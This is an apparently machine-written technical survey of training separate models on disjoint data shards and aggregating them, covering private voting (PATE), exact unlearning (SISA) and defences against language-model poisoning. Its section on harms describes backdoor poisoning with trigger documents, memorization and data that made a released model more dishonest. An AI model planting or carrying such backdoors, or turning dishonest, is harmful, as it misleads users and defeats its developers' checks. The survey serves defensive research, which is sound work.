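# Training separate models on disjoint data and combining their outputs: guarantees and costs, from private voting to language-model safety

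## Why dividing the training data limits the influence of any one record

Training separate models on disjoint data limits how much any single training item can influence a machine-learning system's output. The builder divides the training set into parts that share no items, trains one model on each part alone, and combines the models' outputs into one answer. Since 2007, researchers have used this method to protect privacy, delete data from trained systems, certify predictions against tampering, limit copying and, more recently, suppress unwanted behavior in language models.

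A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights using a collection of records, which may be labeled photographs, patients' files or web pages. Usually, one model is trained on all the records. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain why this makes it hard to determine how any single record affected the model. Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which measures the model's error on a small batch of records and changes the weights slightly to reduce that error. The next batch starts from the changed weights, so once a record has contributed to one step, every later step depends on it to some degree, and it can affect any of the weights.

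The divided design avoids the tracing problem. The builder first assigns every record to exactly one of several disjoint parts, called shards. Each shard then serves to train one shard model, in isolation from the rest; as Bourtoule and colleagues put it, there is "no flow of information" between the models. At the end an aggregation rule, such as a majority vote, turns the shard models' outputs into one output. (Authors also call a shard model a constituent, a teacher, a base classifier or an expert.)

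Adding or removing one training record can change only one of the models, and every later guarantee depends on this fact. Call the shards D₁ to Dₖ, and suppose a record is added to or removed from D₃. The other shards stay the same, so the same training procedure produces the same models from them, and only the third model can differ.

Suppose five shard models classify a photograph, and four vote "cat" and one votes "dog". Adding one training record affects only one model, so at worst one "cat" vote becomes a "dog" vote and "cat" still wins 3 to 2. This holds whatever the record contains and however much it changes that model. Two records added to different shards could change two votes and make "dog" the winner. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give a general formula for the number of changes a vote can withstand. They count an altered record as a removal and an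 insertion, because the new version may belong to a different shard, so altering a single record could also change the result of a 4-to-1 vote.

The argument is appealing largely because it requires no theory of how neural networks learn. In *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems*, Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues (2017) chose the approach partly because a layperson can follow it. If 100 independently trained models label a picture a cat, the label probably does not depend on any one picture in their separate training sets. But one record can still decide a close vote, and a formal privacy guarantee also requires random noise.

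Most ensembles, or combinations of several models, do not confine each record to one model. In bootstrap aggregation, or bagging, each model trains on its own random sample of the full training set. The samples overlap, so one bad record can affect many models. This is acceptable because bagging is meant to improve accuracy. Disjoint shards tend to reduce accuracy, because each model learns from a fraction of the data and is usually weaker than a single model trained on all of it. Combining their outputs recovers only some of the lost accuracy.

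### How a language model produces text

Much of the later work aggregates language models, which output a set of probabilities, whereas a classifier outputs a label. A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example "The dog barked at the", after which a model may rate "cat" as more probable than "chair" or "moon". A decoding procedure selects one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes a new distribution for the next position. Decoding can draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so "Harry" may lead to "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token and so, in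 principle, gives the same text every time.

The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. A 50-token passage appears in about 0.5% of runs if each token has a probability of 0.9, and in about 60% of runs if each has a probability of 0.99. A small increase in the probability of each token can therefore turn a passage that a model almost never reproduces into one that it usually does.

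### Three harms that enter through training data

Poisoning means adding, removing or altering training records to change what the trained model does. The attacker's aim is often a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input, so ordinary tests miss it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on text that included a few poisoned documents. Each poisoned document was a snippet of normal prose followed by the trigger and then gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

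Such a backdoor may not last. Souly and colleagues saw one of their backdoors fade slowly under further training on clean data, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports single-run tests in which 250 documents left no working backdoor after the later training stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Those tests used other backdoors and models of at most 4 billion weights, so they qualify the earlier finding without overturning it. Still, 250 documents are many more than the one record in the voting example. Even a unanimous vote can withstand at most half as many changes as there are shard models, so a proof that covers 250 insertions needs at least 500 shard models.

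Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce or reveal particular training records. Lemley and Cooper describe it as a peak in the next-token distribution so sharp that one training passage dominates all alternatives. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering nearly complete in-copyright books from one of the four commercial models tested, though most of the experiments yielded far less.

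A model can reproduce a training passage without having memorized it, because some text is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a model's success on training text with its success on similar text it never saw. On ten-token stretches of Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen text about 24% as often as training text, so roughly a quarter of the apparent cases of memorization were false. Disjoint shards allow a related comparison within the system. If a passage is in only one shard, the models trained on the other shards show how probable it is to a model that has not seen it.

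Data that looks harmless can also teach unwanted behavior. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) mention a model that took on a nineteenth-century persona after training on outdated bird names. They also mention a business-skills dataset that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, a side effect discovered after release. They automated the search for such data and collected 6,575 datasets that induce one of eight target behaviors. Machine-learning researchers who tried to predict the side effects of 64 datasets were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing.

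Screening can miss training data that changes a model's behavior. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) on examples that people and language models had already screened for any link to Ronald Reagan. When asked for a favorite leader, the model named Reagan in 9.4% of answers before fine-tuning and 98.4% afterwards. Keyword search and a language-model judge flagged nothing in the data.

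A serious objection to part of this evidence concerns subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through innocuous output such as lists of numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. Wang and colleagues used LoRA for the Reagan experiment, and Ye and colleagues used it in their search, so the size of those effects may not carry over to full training. The Opus 4.7 case is harder to set aside because it arose in a released product.

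### Votes, averages and minimums

How much the division helps against any of these harms depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose five language models receive the prompt "The dog barked at the", and poisoning has given the fifth a strong preference for "moon". For simplicity, the vocabulary has three tokens.

| Next token | Each of four models | Fifth model | Average | Minimum | Minimum, rescaled to sum to 1 |
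|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.600 | 0.060 | 0.492 | 0.060 | 0.594 |
| stranger | 0.399 | 0.040 | 0.327 | 0.040 | 0.396 |
| moon | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.181 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

If each model votes for its most probable token, "cat" wins 4 to 1. Sampling from the average of the models' probabilities gives "moon" 18% of the time, although four of the five models assign it a probability of one in a thousand. Averaging limits each model's share to one fifth, which is still far too much for an output that should almost never appear. Taking the minimum scores each token by the lowest probability any model assigns it, so one model cannot raise a token's score by itself.

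*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) compares averaging two models' probabilities with taking the minimum. If one model makes a token ten times as probable and the other leaves it unchanged, the average is 5.5 times the original probability. The minimum does not change until the rescaling step.

The last column shows the effect of rescaling. The minimums add up to only 0.101 because the fifth model overlaps so little with the others, and dividing by 0.101 raises "moon" from 0.001 to about 0.010. An extreme model cannot force its own token into the output, but it can lower the total so much that rescaling inflates the remaining scores. The alternative is to abstain, returning no output when the models agree too little. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) takes this approach and compares the choice of rule to the choice between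 a mean and a median, since one extreme value can shift the mean a lot but barely moves the median. Under its rule, an attacker has to plant the same backdoor in several models. The paper acknowledges that even benign language models may overlap very little, and that a rule of this kind also discards good answers that only one model could give. The aggregation rule cannot distinguish a rare fact that appears in a single record from a secret that does.

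Averaging can also let one model decide a label. Suppose four classifiers give "cat" a probability of 0.55 and "dog" 0.45, while a fifth gives "dog" a probability of 1. "Cat" wins the vote 4 to 1, but "dog" wins the average, 0.56 to 0.44. Bourtoule and colleagues nevertheless tried averaging, because a vote discards what each model computed about the runner-up. Averaging is safe for their purpose, which is deleting records, because they retrain the affected model after a deletion and its earlier effect on the average no longer matters. A defense against poisoning or leakage can't rely on retraining later, so it needs a rule that limits each model's influence from the start.

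### Conditions for the argument

Each unit the system is meant to protect, whether a record, a person, a book or a supplier of data, has to lie inside one shard. If one person's emails are spread over all five shards, removing that person changes all five models, and the 4-to-1 argument no longer protects them. Copies of the same text in several shards cause the same problem. A guarantee that counts records does not cover poisoning by a supplier, because, as Narang and colleagues point out, a hostile supplier can corrupt everything it delivers. Their remedy is to train one model per supplier, which requires knowing who supplied what. A random split would also fail to isolate the side effects of harmless-looking data, because these come from the make-up of a whole dataset, and each shard would have much the same make-up.

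The rule that assigns records to shards must also keep one record from affecting where the others go. If records are assigned to shards in rotation, inserting one at the top moves every later record to the next shard, so all the shards change. Levine and Feizi avoid this by computing each record's shard from that record's content alone.

Preprocessing and aggregation can also break the isolation between shards. Image classifiers usually rescale their inputs by constants such as the average brightness of the training images. Levine and Feizi noticed that an earlier implementation computed these constants from the entire training set even when the model trained on a small part of it, so they computed them separately for each shard. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training an extra model to weigh the shard models' predictions, but dropped the idea because the gains were modest and the extra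 model would have learned from records that someone might later want deleted. Abadi and colleagues add that the protection covers only the combined output. Anyone who obtains a shard model's weights can look for whatever that model memorized.

Training a language model from scratch on each shard takes a lot of compute, so the shard models often start as copies of a single base model pretrained on a large undivided corpus, and only the fine-tuning data is split into shards. The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. A backdoor or a memorized passage in the base model can persist in all five copies, and if it does, a vote or a minimum won't filter it out because the copies agree.

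## Noisy voting for privacy, 2007 to 2018

The divided design began as a way to publish statistics about confidential records. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011), in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, the full version of a paper from 2007, wanted to let outsiders run almost any calculation on a confidential database without learning about any one person in it. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, first published in 2006, had set out the usual method of adding random noise to the true answer in proportion to the most that one record could change it. This works well for an average but badly for clustering, which summarizes many points by a few central ones, because in some datasets moving a single point can shift the best centers a long way. Noise large enough to hide such a shift would obscure the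 centers of every dataset, including those in which no single point matters much.

Sample-and-aggregate, the alternative from Nissim and coauthors, runs the calculation separately on many small blocks of the data. It then combines the results with a rule that a few of them cannot shift far, such as a median, and adds noise. If two thirds of the blocks give answers within a narrow interval, the median lies in that interval and stays there even if almost a sixth of the answers change. A little noise is then enough for privacy, and nobody has to analyze the calculation itself. Because each block is small, the method is accurate only when a small sample of the data would give nearly the same answer as the whole.

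Nissim and colleagues describe the blocks as a random partition, but to simplify the proof they draw each block as an independent random sample. One record can then fall into several blocks, though very probably no more than the square root of the number of blocks, which means at most 15 when there are 250. If the blocks are strictly disjoint, each record falls into only one.

### The definition of differential privacy

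The guarantee behind this work is differential privacy. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a randomized procedure, such as a training algorithm. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, including a patient's record can raise the probability of any output by at most about 11%. At ε = 2 the limit is a factor of 7.4, and at ε = 8 it is a factor of nearly 3,000, which is a weak formal guarantee. The term δ is a small allowance, typically one in 100,000 or less. Abadi and colleagues point out that it can be read as the probability of a failure that causes a loss of privacy. The definition would permit the system to reveal a few records outright, and nothing would detect it.

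The definition has two consequences. The first, known as post-processing, is that any further computation on a private output keeps the same guarantee, provided it does not use the data again (Chen, Kerkouche and Fritz, 2023, *A Unified View of Differentially Private Deep Generative Modeling*). The second is that privacy losses add up, so t answers that are each ε-differentially private are together tε-differentially private. The data owner therefore sets a limit on the total loss, called the privacy budget, and stops answering once it is reached.

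### Teachers, votes and a student

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) brought the idea to neural networks in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. They named their method Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) and called the shard models teachers. PATE works as follows.

1. The data owner splits the private records into disjoint shards and trains one teacher on each, by any method.
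2. Every teacher predicts a label for an unlabeled public example, and the owner counts the votes for each label.
3. The owner adds an independent random number to each count, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/γ, and releases only the label with the highest noisy count.
4. The owner repeats this for a fixed number of public examples.
5. A new model, the student, trains on the public examples and their noisy labels. Only the student goes into service.

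The privacy of one answer follows from the disjoint shards, because adding or removing a record changes only one teacher. At most, that teacher's vote moves from one label to another, which lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. The Laplace distribution has a density proportional to e^(−γ|z|), so shifting a count by 1 changes the probability density of any noisy value by a factor of at most e^γ. Shifting two counts gives a factor of at most e^(2γ), and picking the highest noisy count is post-processing, so each answer is (2γ, 0)-differentially private. A smaller γ means more noise and more privacy. In their main experiments, Papernot and colleagues set γ to 0.05, which means a noise scale of 20. Their theorem then gives a privacy loss of 0.1 per answer, although their experimental section gives 0.05.

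Chen and colleagues apply the same bound to replacing a record, which holds only if the new version goes to the old one's shard.

Training a student has two advantages over letting the teachers answer users directly. First, every answer from the teachers uses up some of the privacy budget, so a public service built on them would have to shut down after a limited number of queries. The student's answers are post-processing and use no more of it, however many people query the student. Second, noisy voting doesn't protect the teachers' weights, which may contain memorized records. The student's weights can be published because it has seen only public examples and noisy labels. Abadi and colleagues add that the owner can then discard the teachers.

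Without the noise, a student model would protect privacy much less. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as a privacy measure by itself. It found that distillation gave only limited protection against attempts to infer whether particular records had been in the private data. These attacks could succeed without querying the target model on any of the private records, because those records strongly influence its predictions on some other inputs.

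### Why agreement makes an answer cheap

Adding up the worst-case privacy loss of every answer uses up the budget quickly. A hundred answers at ε = 0.1 each total ε = 10. A tighter composition theorem lowers this to 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but a thousand answers still total about 26 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Papernot and colleagues reached much lower totals by accounting for how the teachers actually voted.

Consider 250 teachers, two labels and Laplace noise of scale 20. On one photograph 240 teachers vote "cat" and 10 vote "dog", and on another the vote is 130 to 120. The formulas in the 2016 paper give these values:

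| | 240 to 10 | 130 to 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the noise makes "dog" win | 0.000034 | 0.379 |
| The same after one teacher switches to "dog" | 0.000038 | 0.402 |
| ε for 100 such answers, at δ = 10⁻⁵ | 1.44 | 5.3 |

In the lopsided vote, switching one teacher's vote raises the probability of "dog" by about 10%, close to the worst case. But "dog" wins only about three times in 100,000. Otherwise the answer is "cat", which reveals almost nothing about any particular record because its probability is nearly 1 with or without that record. In the close vote, both labels come up often, and either one gives some evidence about the record.

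Pure differential privacy considers only the most revealing output, however rare, so it prices both votes at about the same level. To benefit from the difference, the 2016 paper uses the moments accountant, a method from earlier work on private training. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under D and under D′. For a chosen order λ, the accountant computes log E[exp(λ · loss)], which gives large losses extra weight but also weights each output by how often it occurs. These charges add up over the queries, and the total converts to ε by the formula

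ε = (total charge + ln(1/δ)) / λ,

using whichever λ gives the lowest value. At λ = 8, the highest order the paper uses, the close vote costs 0.36, which is the general ceiling for any query. The lopsided vote costs about 0.00007, some 5,000 times less. Nearly all of the 1.44 in the table comes from the ln(1/δ) term, which would be there after a single query.

More teachers tend to help, because the gap between the top two counts grows with the number of voters while one record can still change only one vote. The benefit ends when the shards become too small for the teachers to learn the task.

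### Gaussian noise and the option not to answer

In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018), Papernot, Song and colleagues replaced the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which produces extreme values far less often. In the 240-to-10 vote, "dog" wins 2.4 times in 100,000 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 40, slightly less often than with Laplace noise of scale 20, whose standard deviation is only 28. So the owner can add more noise and still get the right label. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) compared a wider family of noise distributions for this kind of vote and found the Gaussian close to the best.

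The new noise required new accounting. Rényi differential privacy limits the Rényi divergence between the output distributions P and Q that the two neighboring datasets produce:

D_λ(P‖Q) = (1/(λ−1)) · log E_{x∼Q}[(P(x)/Q(x))^λ].

Rényi differential privacy is closely related to the moments accountant and works the same way. Privacy losses at one order λ add up, and a total of ρ converts to ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/(λ−1). An answer with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has a privacy loss of at most λ/σ². For σ = 40 this is λ/1600, one-eighth of the λ/200 bound for Laplace noise of scale 20. Both bounds hold for any set of votes. As before, a bound that depends on the votes is much lower when the teachers agree.

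The 2018 paper also let the system withhold an answer. Queries on which the teachers disagree use the most privacy budget, and their labels are the most likely to be wrong, so leaving them out improves both privacy and accuracy. The rule, Confident-GNMax, adds noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the highest vote count and compares the result with a threshold T. If the result reaches T, the rule adds fresh, smaller noise (standard deviation σ₂) to all the counts and releases the label with the highest noisy count. Otherwise it returns nothing, and the student trains without that example.

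The check also needs noise because whether the teachers agree depends on the private data. For MNIST, with 250 teachers, the settings were T = 200, σ₁ = 150 and σ₂ = 40. With this much noise, the filter is rough. A top count of 240 passes about 61% of the time, and one of 130 still passes 32% of the time. The noise is large because every query goes through the check, so each check must use little of the privacy budget. One record changes the top count by at most 1, which limits the privacy loss from a check to λ/45,000, about one twenty-eighth of the upper bound for an answer. Another variant, Interactive-GNMax, compares the teachers' votes with the student's own predictions and saves the budget for examples on which they differ.

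### Accuracy and privacy in the experiments

The two papers tested PATE on small images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, and Glyph contains 150 symbols rendered in several hundred thousand computer fonts. The baseline is a single model trained on all the private data without privacy protection. LNMax is the original rule, which uses Laplace noise.

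| Dataset and rule | Teachers | Queries answered | ε | Student accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LNMax | 250 | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, LNMax | 250 | 1,000 | 8.03 | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, Confident-GNMax | 250 | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN, LNMax | 250 | 500 | 5.04 | 82.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN, LNMax | 250 | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN, Confident-GNMax | 250 | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
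| Glyph, LNMax | 5,000 | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph, Confident-GNMax | 5,000 | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |
| Glyph, Interactive-GNMax | 5,000 | 4,341 | 0.837 | 73.2% | 82.2% |

The values of δ were 10⁻⁵ for MNIST, 10⁻⁶ for SVHN and 10⁻⁸ for Glyph. (For Glyph, the running text of the 2018 paper disagrees with its table: it gives 73.5% at ε = 1.02 for Confident-GNMax and 10,422 answers for the interactive rule.)

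Dividing the data made the individual teachers less accurate. The MNIST teachers each trained on only about 200 images and averaged 84% accuracy. The noisy vote of all 250 was 93% accurate, and the student reached 98%. The student did better than the vote that supplied its labels because it also learned what digits look like from thousands of unlabeled images, which used none of the privacy budget. Papernot and colleagues caution that this may work less well where categories are not as visually distinct as digits. They also tested the MNIST students on only 1,000 images, so 98.0% and 98.1% differ by one image.

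PATE does not depend on neural networks either. Random forests (collections of decision trees) served as teachers and student in a test that used hospital records to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The student was right 93.9% of the time at ε = 1.44, about as often as the unprotected model.

Glyph is the hardest and most informative of these tests. Its private data was 65 million images, at least 10% of them mislabeled, and some symbols were five times as common as others. The best student's accuracy was almost seven points below the baseline. Papernot and colleagues suggest that rare symbols need more queries than the privacy budget allows, and report that even a model trained on 200,000 queries reached only 77% accuracy. They also point to the mislabeled images, on which the teachers tend to disagree, so answering uses more of that budget.

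The main alternative, DP-SGD, trains one model on all the data. At each training step, it limits how much any record can contribute to the gradient and adds noise. The best earlier MNIST result with DP-SGD was 97% at ε = 8, while PATE reached 98% with a stronger privacy guarantee, ε = 2.04. The comparison is not quite even, since the DP-SGD model started from a weaker baseline and used no public images. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) cites a later comparison that also favored PATE at an equal privacy budget. It also cites a variant that uses the public examples differently to avoid splitting the data.

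### Public data and the cost of each answer

PATE needs unlabeled public examples that resemble the private ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DPlis*, work on noisy gradients instead because, they say, PATE needs a large dataset of this kind and one is not always available. Papernot and colleagues argue that public collections exist for images, text and even medical data. Their experiments do not really test this, because the "public" images came from held-out parts of the same benchmarks and so matched the private images as closely as possible. A hospital with unusual patients would have more trouble finding similar public data.

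PATE also has no general guarantee of approaching the best available classifier as the data grows. *Revisiting Model-Agnostic Private Learning* (2020) constructs a case in which no available classifier is perfect and the teachers' majority vote is much worse than the best one. The paper proposes a less demanding standard, the majority vote of infinitely many teachers that each train on a shard of the same size. PATE can be expected to match this standard where the teachers tend to agree.

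The privacy budget limits how much a student can learn, and researchers disagreed about how best to use it. *Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability* (2018) uses budget only on "unstable" queries, those with a small gap between the top two counts, and proves bounds on accuracy, which the PATE papers do not. *Privately Answering Classification Queries in the Agnostic PAC Model* (2019) describes the algorithm as returning the majority label when the gap is large enough and a random label otherwise. The algorithm relies on the sparse vector technique, a standard way to use budget only on exceptional queries. Papernot and colleagues considered that technique and found that it did not seem to save budget in their setting, where the system answers a constant fraction of all queries. In their interactive experiments, the threshold checks used a third to a half of the budget.

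The privacy loss per answer matters much more for text than for images, because an image needs one label from a short list, while a passage needs a choice among thousands of tokens at every position. Later adaptations of PATE to language models are largely attempts to limit the total loss.

### What the votes and epsilon reveal

*In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone who can repeat a query can work out the vote counts, even though the owner releases only the winning label. Without noise, the same photograph always gets the same label. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 40, the 130-to-120 vote returns "dog" about 43% of the time and the 240-to-10 vote almost never does, so the frequencies of the labels reveal the gap. The attack records these frequencies and searches for the vote counts that best explain them. It recovered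 the counts almost exactly while staying within the privacy budgets of the MNIST and SVHN experiments, and it worked better when the noise was larger.

The vote counts can themselves reveal sensitive information. In one test, 250 teachers used census data without the education columns to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. People with doctorates made up about 1% of the data, so each teacher had seen few of them, and the teachers tended to disagree about their incomes. Guessing that a person had a doctorate whenever fewer than 75% of the teachers agreed had a precision of 75% on a test set with equal numbers of people with and without doctorates.

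The attack exposes the person described in the query. It does not break differential privacy, which protects the people in the training data. The attack also requires repeated access to the teachers, so publishing only the student prevents ordinary users from carrying it out. Whoever trains the student can still do so, as can users of any service that offers the teachers' noisy votes.

Publishing ε also reveals something about the private records, because the low values in the table depend on how strongly the teachers agreed, and their agreement depends on those records. The 2016 paper does not correct its values for this, but estimates that the noise needed to do so would have a scale below 0.5 for MNIST and below 1.0 for SVHN. Setting this noise by the worst case for a single query would not be enough, because one record can change a teacher's vote on every query the student makes.

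The 2018 paper solves this with smooth sensitivity, a technique that Nissim and colleagues developed alongside sample-and-aggregate. It sets the noise according to how much ε could change for datasets near the actual one, giving nearer datasets more weight, so that the amount of noise does not itself reveal the data. This raised the expected ε for MNIST from 2.00 to 2.52, plus noise of about 0.39, and raised ε for the interactive Glyph run from 0.84 to 1.00. Chen and colleagues say that PATE's results need this step before they can be compared with those of methods whose ε does not depend on the data. The corrected MNIST value is still far below the ε of 8 in the earlier noisy-gradient result, but it is somewhat optimistic because Papernot and colleagues chose some of the settings with full access to the private data.

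## Deleting data by retraining one part, 2019 to 2023

Noisy voting limits what a model reveals about a person, but it does not help someone who later wants their data removed from the model. European law gives people a right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten, and California and Canada have similar provisions. Deleting a row from a database does not undo the row's effect on a model already trained on it. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) quotes 2020 draft guidance in which the UK's Information Commissioner's Office warned that erasure "may not be possible without re-training the model" or deleting it.

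Retraining a model from scratch without the deleted record always removes its influence. But Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* that training a modern model can take weeks and cost millions of dollars. Few owners could afford to retrain for every deletion request.

Subtracting a record's contribution from the weights would take less computation than retraining. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, AmnesiacML, which stores the change each batch of records makes to the weights and later subtracts the changes made by batches that contained the deleted record. This does not guarantee complete removal, because the changes made by later batches also depend on the record and stay in the model. There is also no single correct set of weights to return to, because training takes the records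 in random order and two runs on the same data end with different weights. An earlier method by Cao and Yang could remove a record exactly, but Bourtoule and colleagues explain that it needs a learning algorithm whose queries to the data follow an order fixed in advance. In neural-network training, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones.

### The definition of exact unlearning

Because training is random, Bourtoule and colleagues define deletion by comparing probability distributions over models. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset with one person's data added. Unlearning is exact if training on D′ and then deleting that person's data produces the same distribution of models as training on D alone. A model left after deletion may have different weights from one that never saw the data, but both procedures are equally likely to produce any given model.

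Mercuri and colleagues apply the same test to a model's predictions instead of its weights, and call any method that fails it approximate. One approximate standard allows the probability of any prediction to differ between the two procedures by a factor of at most e^ε.

This definition of deletion resembles differential privacy, which Bourtoule and colleagues considered and rejected. A differentially private model limits each record's influence, but the limit is above zero, and a person who has asked for erasure is entitled to have their record's influence removed entirely. Only ε = 0 would meet the definition, and a model trained that way would be the same whatever the data contained, so it could not learn anything. Perfect deletion does not guarantee privacy either, because a system can still leak the records it keeps.

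### How SISA works

Bourtoule and colleagues propose SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The builder splits the data at random into S shards, trains a separate model on each in isolation, and divides each shard into R slices. Each model trains first on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2 together, and so on until it has trained on the whole shard. The builder saves the model's weights after each step. To answer a query, the system takes a majority vote of the shard models or averages their probabilities.

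Suppose a record in slice 30 of shard 7 has to go, in a system with 20 shards of 50 slices each.

1. The owner looks up the record's shard and slice and deletes the record.
2. The owner discards the current model for shard 7 and every version saved after slice 30 came in.
3. Training resumes from the version saved after slice 29, which had never seen the record, and repeats the remaining stages without it.
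4. The new model takes its place in the vote. The other 19 models stay as they were.

The proof that deletion is exact is short if each record is assigned to a shard independently at random. The other records' assignments then don't depend on the deleted record. The 19 other models never depended on it either, and shard 7's model is retrained with the same procedure on the same data it would have had without that record.

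After a deletion, a SISA system matches one that was divided in the same way but never had the record. Either may be much less accurate than an undivided model. The guarantee also depends on the owner being honest. A person who asks for erasure cannot check a model's weights for traces of their data, so Bourtoule and colleagues suggest that owners publish their code or let regulators audit it.

Slicing works only for models that can continue training from a saved state, such as neural networks. A decision tree has to be rebuilt from scratch. Slicing also takes storage, since 20 shards of 50 slices each mean 1,000 saved sets of weights. The paper calls this a good trade because disk space was much cheaper than graphics processor time, and many builders save intermediate versions anyway.

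### What a deletion costs

The cost estimates assume that training time is proportional to the number of records processed, which Bourtoule and colleagues confirmed on three datasets. With N records in S equal shards, deleting one record means retraining on about N/S records instead of N. If the owner handles K requests one at a time, the expected total is

(N/S + 1/(2S) − 1)·K − K²/(2S),

which is close to KN/S while K is small compared with N. Twenty requests to a 20-shard system therefore cost about as much as one full retraining.

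The owner can save work by collecting requests and handling them as a batch, because a shard that contains several of the records needs retraining only once. A random request misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, and all K requests miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

S · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K).

With 20 shards, a batch of 20 requests affects about 13 shards on average, and a batch of 60 affects about 19, so the owner retrains nearly everything. This fits the finding by Bourtoule and colleagues that the benefit ends at about three requests per shard. Adding shards changes that threshold little, because with any large number of shards, an average of three requests per shard leaves only about 5% of them untouched.

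Slicing saves less than one might expect. With four slices, the stages process one quarter, two quarters, three quarters and all of the shard, or 2.5 shards' worth of data in total. A deletion from the last slice repeats only the last stage, which is 1 unit out of 2.5. A deletion from the first slice repeats all 2.5. The average over the four slices is 1.875, or 75% of the full cost. The late stages are the largest, and every deletion repeats at least the last one. For R slices, the expected share is

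2/3 + 1/(3R),

so even with unlimited slices the average speed-up for one request cannot exceed 1.5. The best case, a record in the last slice, gives (R + 1)/2, or 25.5 with 50 slices. If two requests fall in the same shard, training has to restart from the earlier of the two slices, and the average gain drops to at most 1.2. The comparison is fair because Bourtoule and colleagues adjusted the number of passes over the data so that training with slices took no longer than training without them. With that adjustment, slicing did not reduce accuracy.

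### Speed and accuracy in the experiments

The main tests used 20 shards, each split into 50 slices, and deleted about 0.003% of each dataset in one batch. Purchase contains shopping records in two classes. ImageNet contains 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and Mini-ImageNet is a tenth of that size and has 100 classes. The calculated speed-ups in this table come from combining the formulas for shards and slices.

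| Dataset | Requests | Shards affected, on average | Calculated speed-up | Reported speed-up | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 4 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 8.01 | 16.7 points |
| Purchase | 8 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 4.63 | under 2 points |
| SVHN | 18 | 12.1 | 2.2 | 2.45 | under 2 points |
| ImageNet | 39 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 1.36 | 19.45 points (top-5) |

The speed-up depends almost entirely on the number of requests rather than the difficulty of the task. ImageNet had the smallest speed-up because 39 requests affect 17 of the 20 shards.

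SISA saves time only within a narrow range of deletion requests. Bourtoule and colleagues defend that range by citing Google's experience with the right to be forgotten in search results, where requests amounted to roughly one in a million records. But the saving depends on the number of requests per shard, not their share of the dataset. In a dataset of a billion records, that rate would produce 1,000 requests, and a batch of that size would affect every shard if there were 20. A larger dataset can support more shards, which would restore some of the saving.

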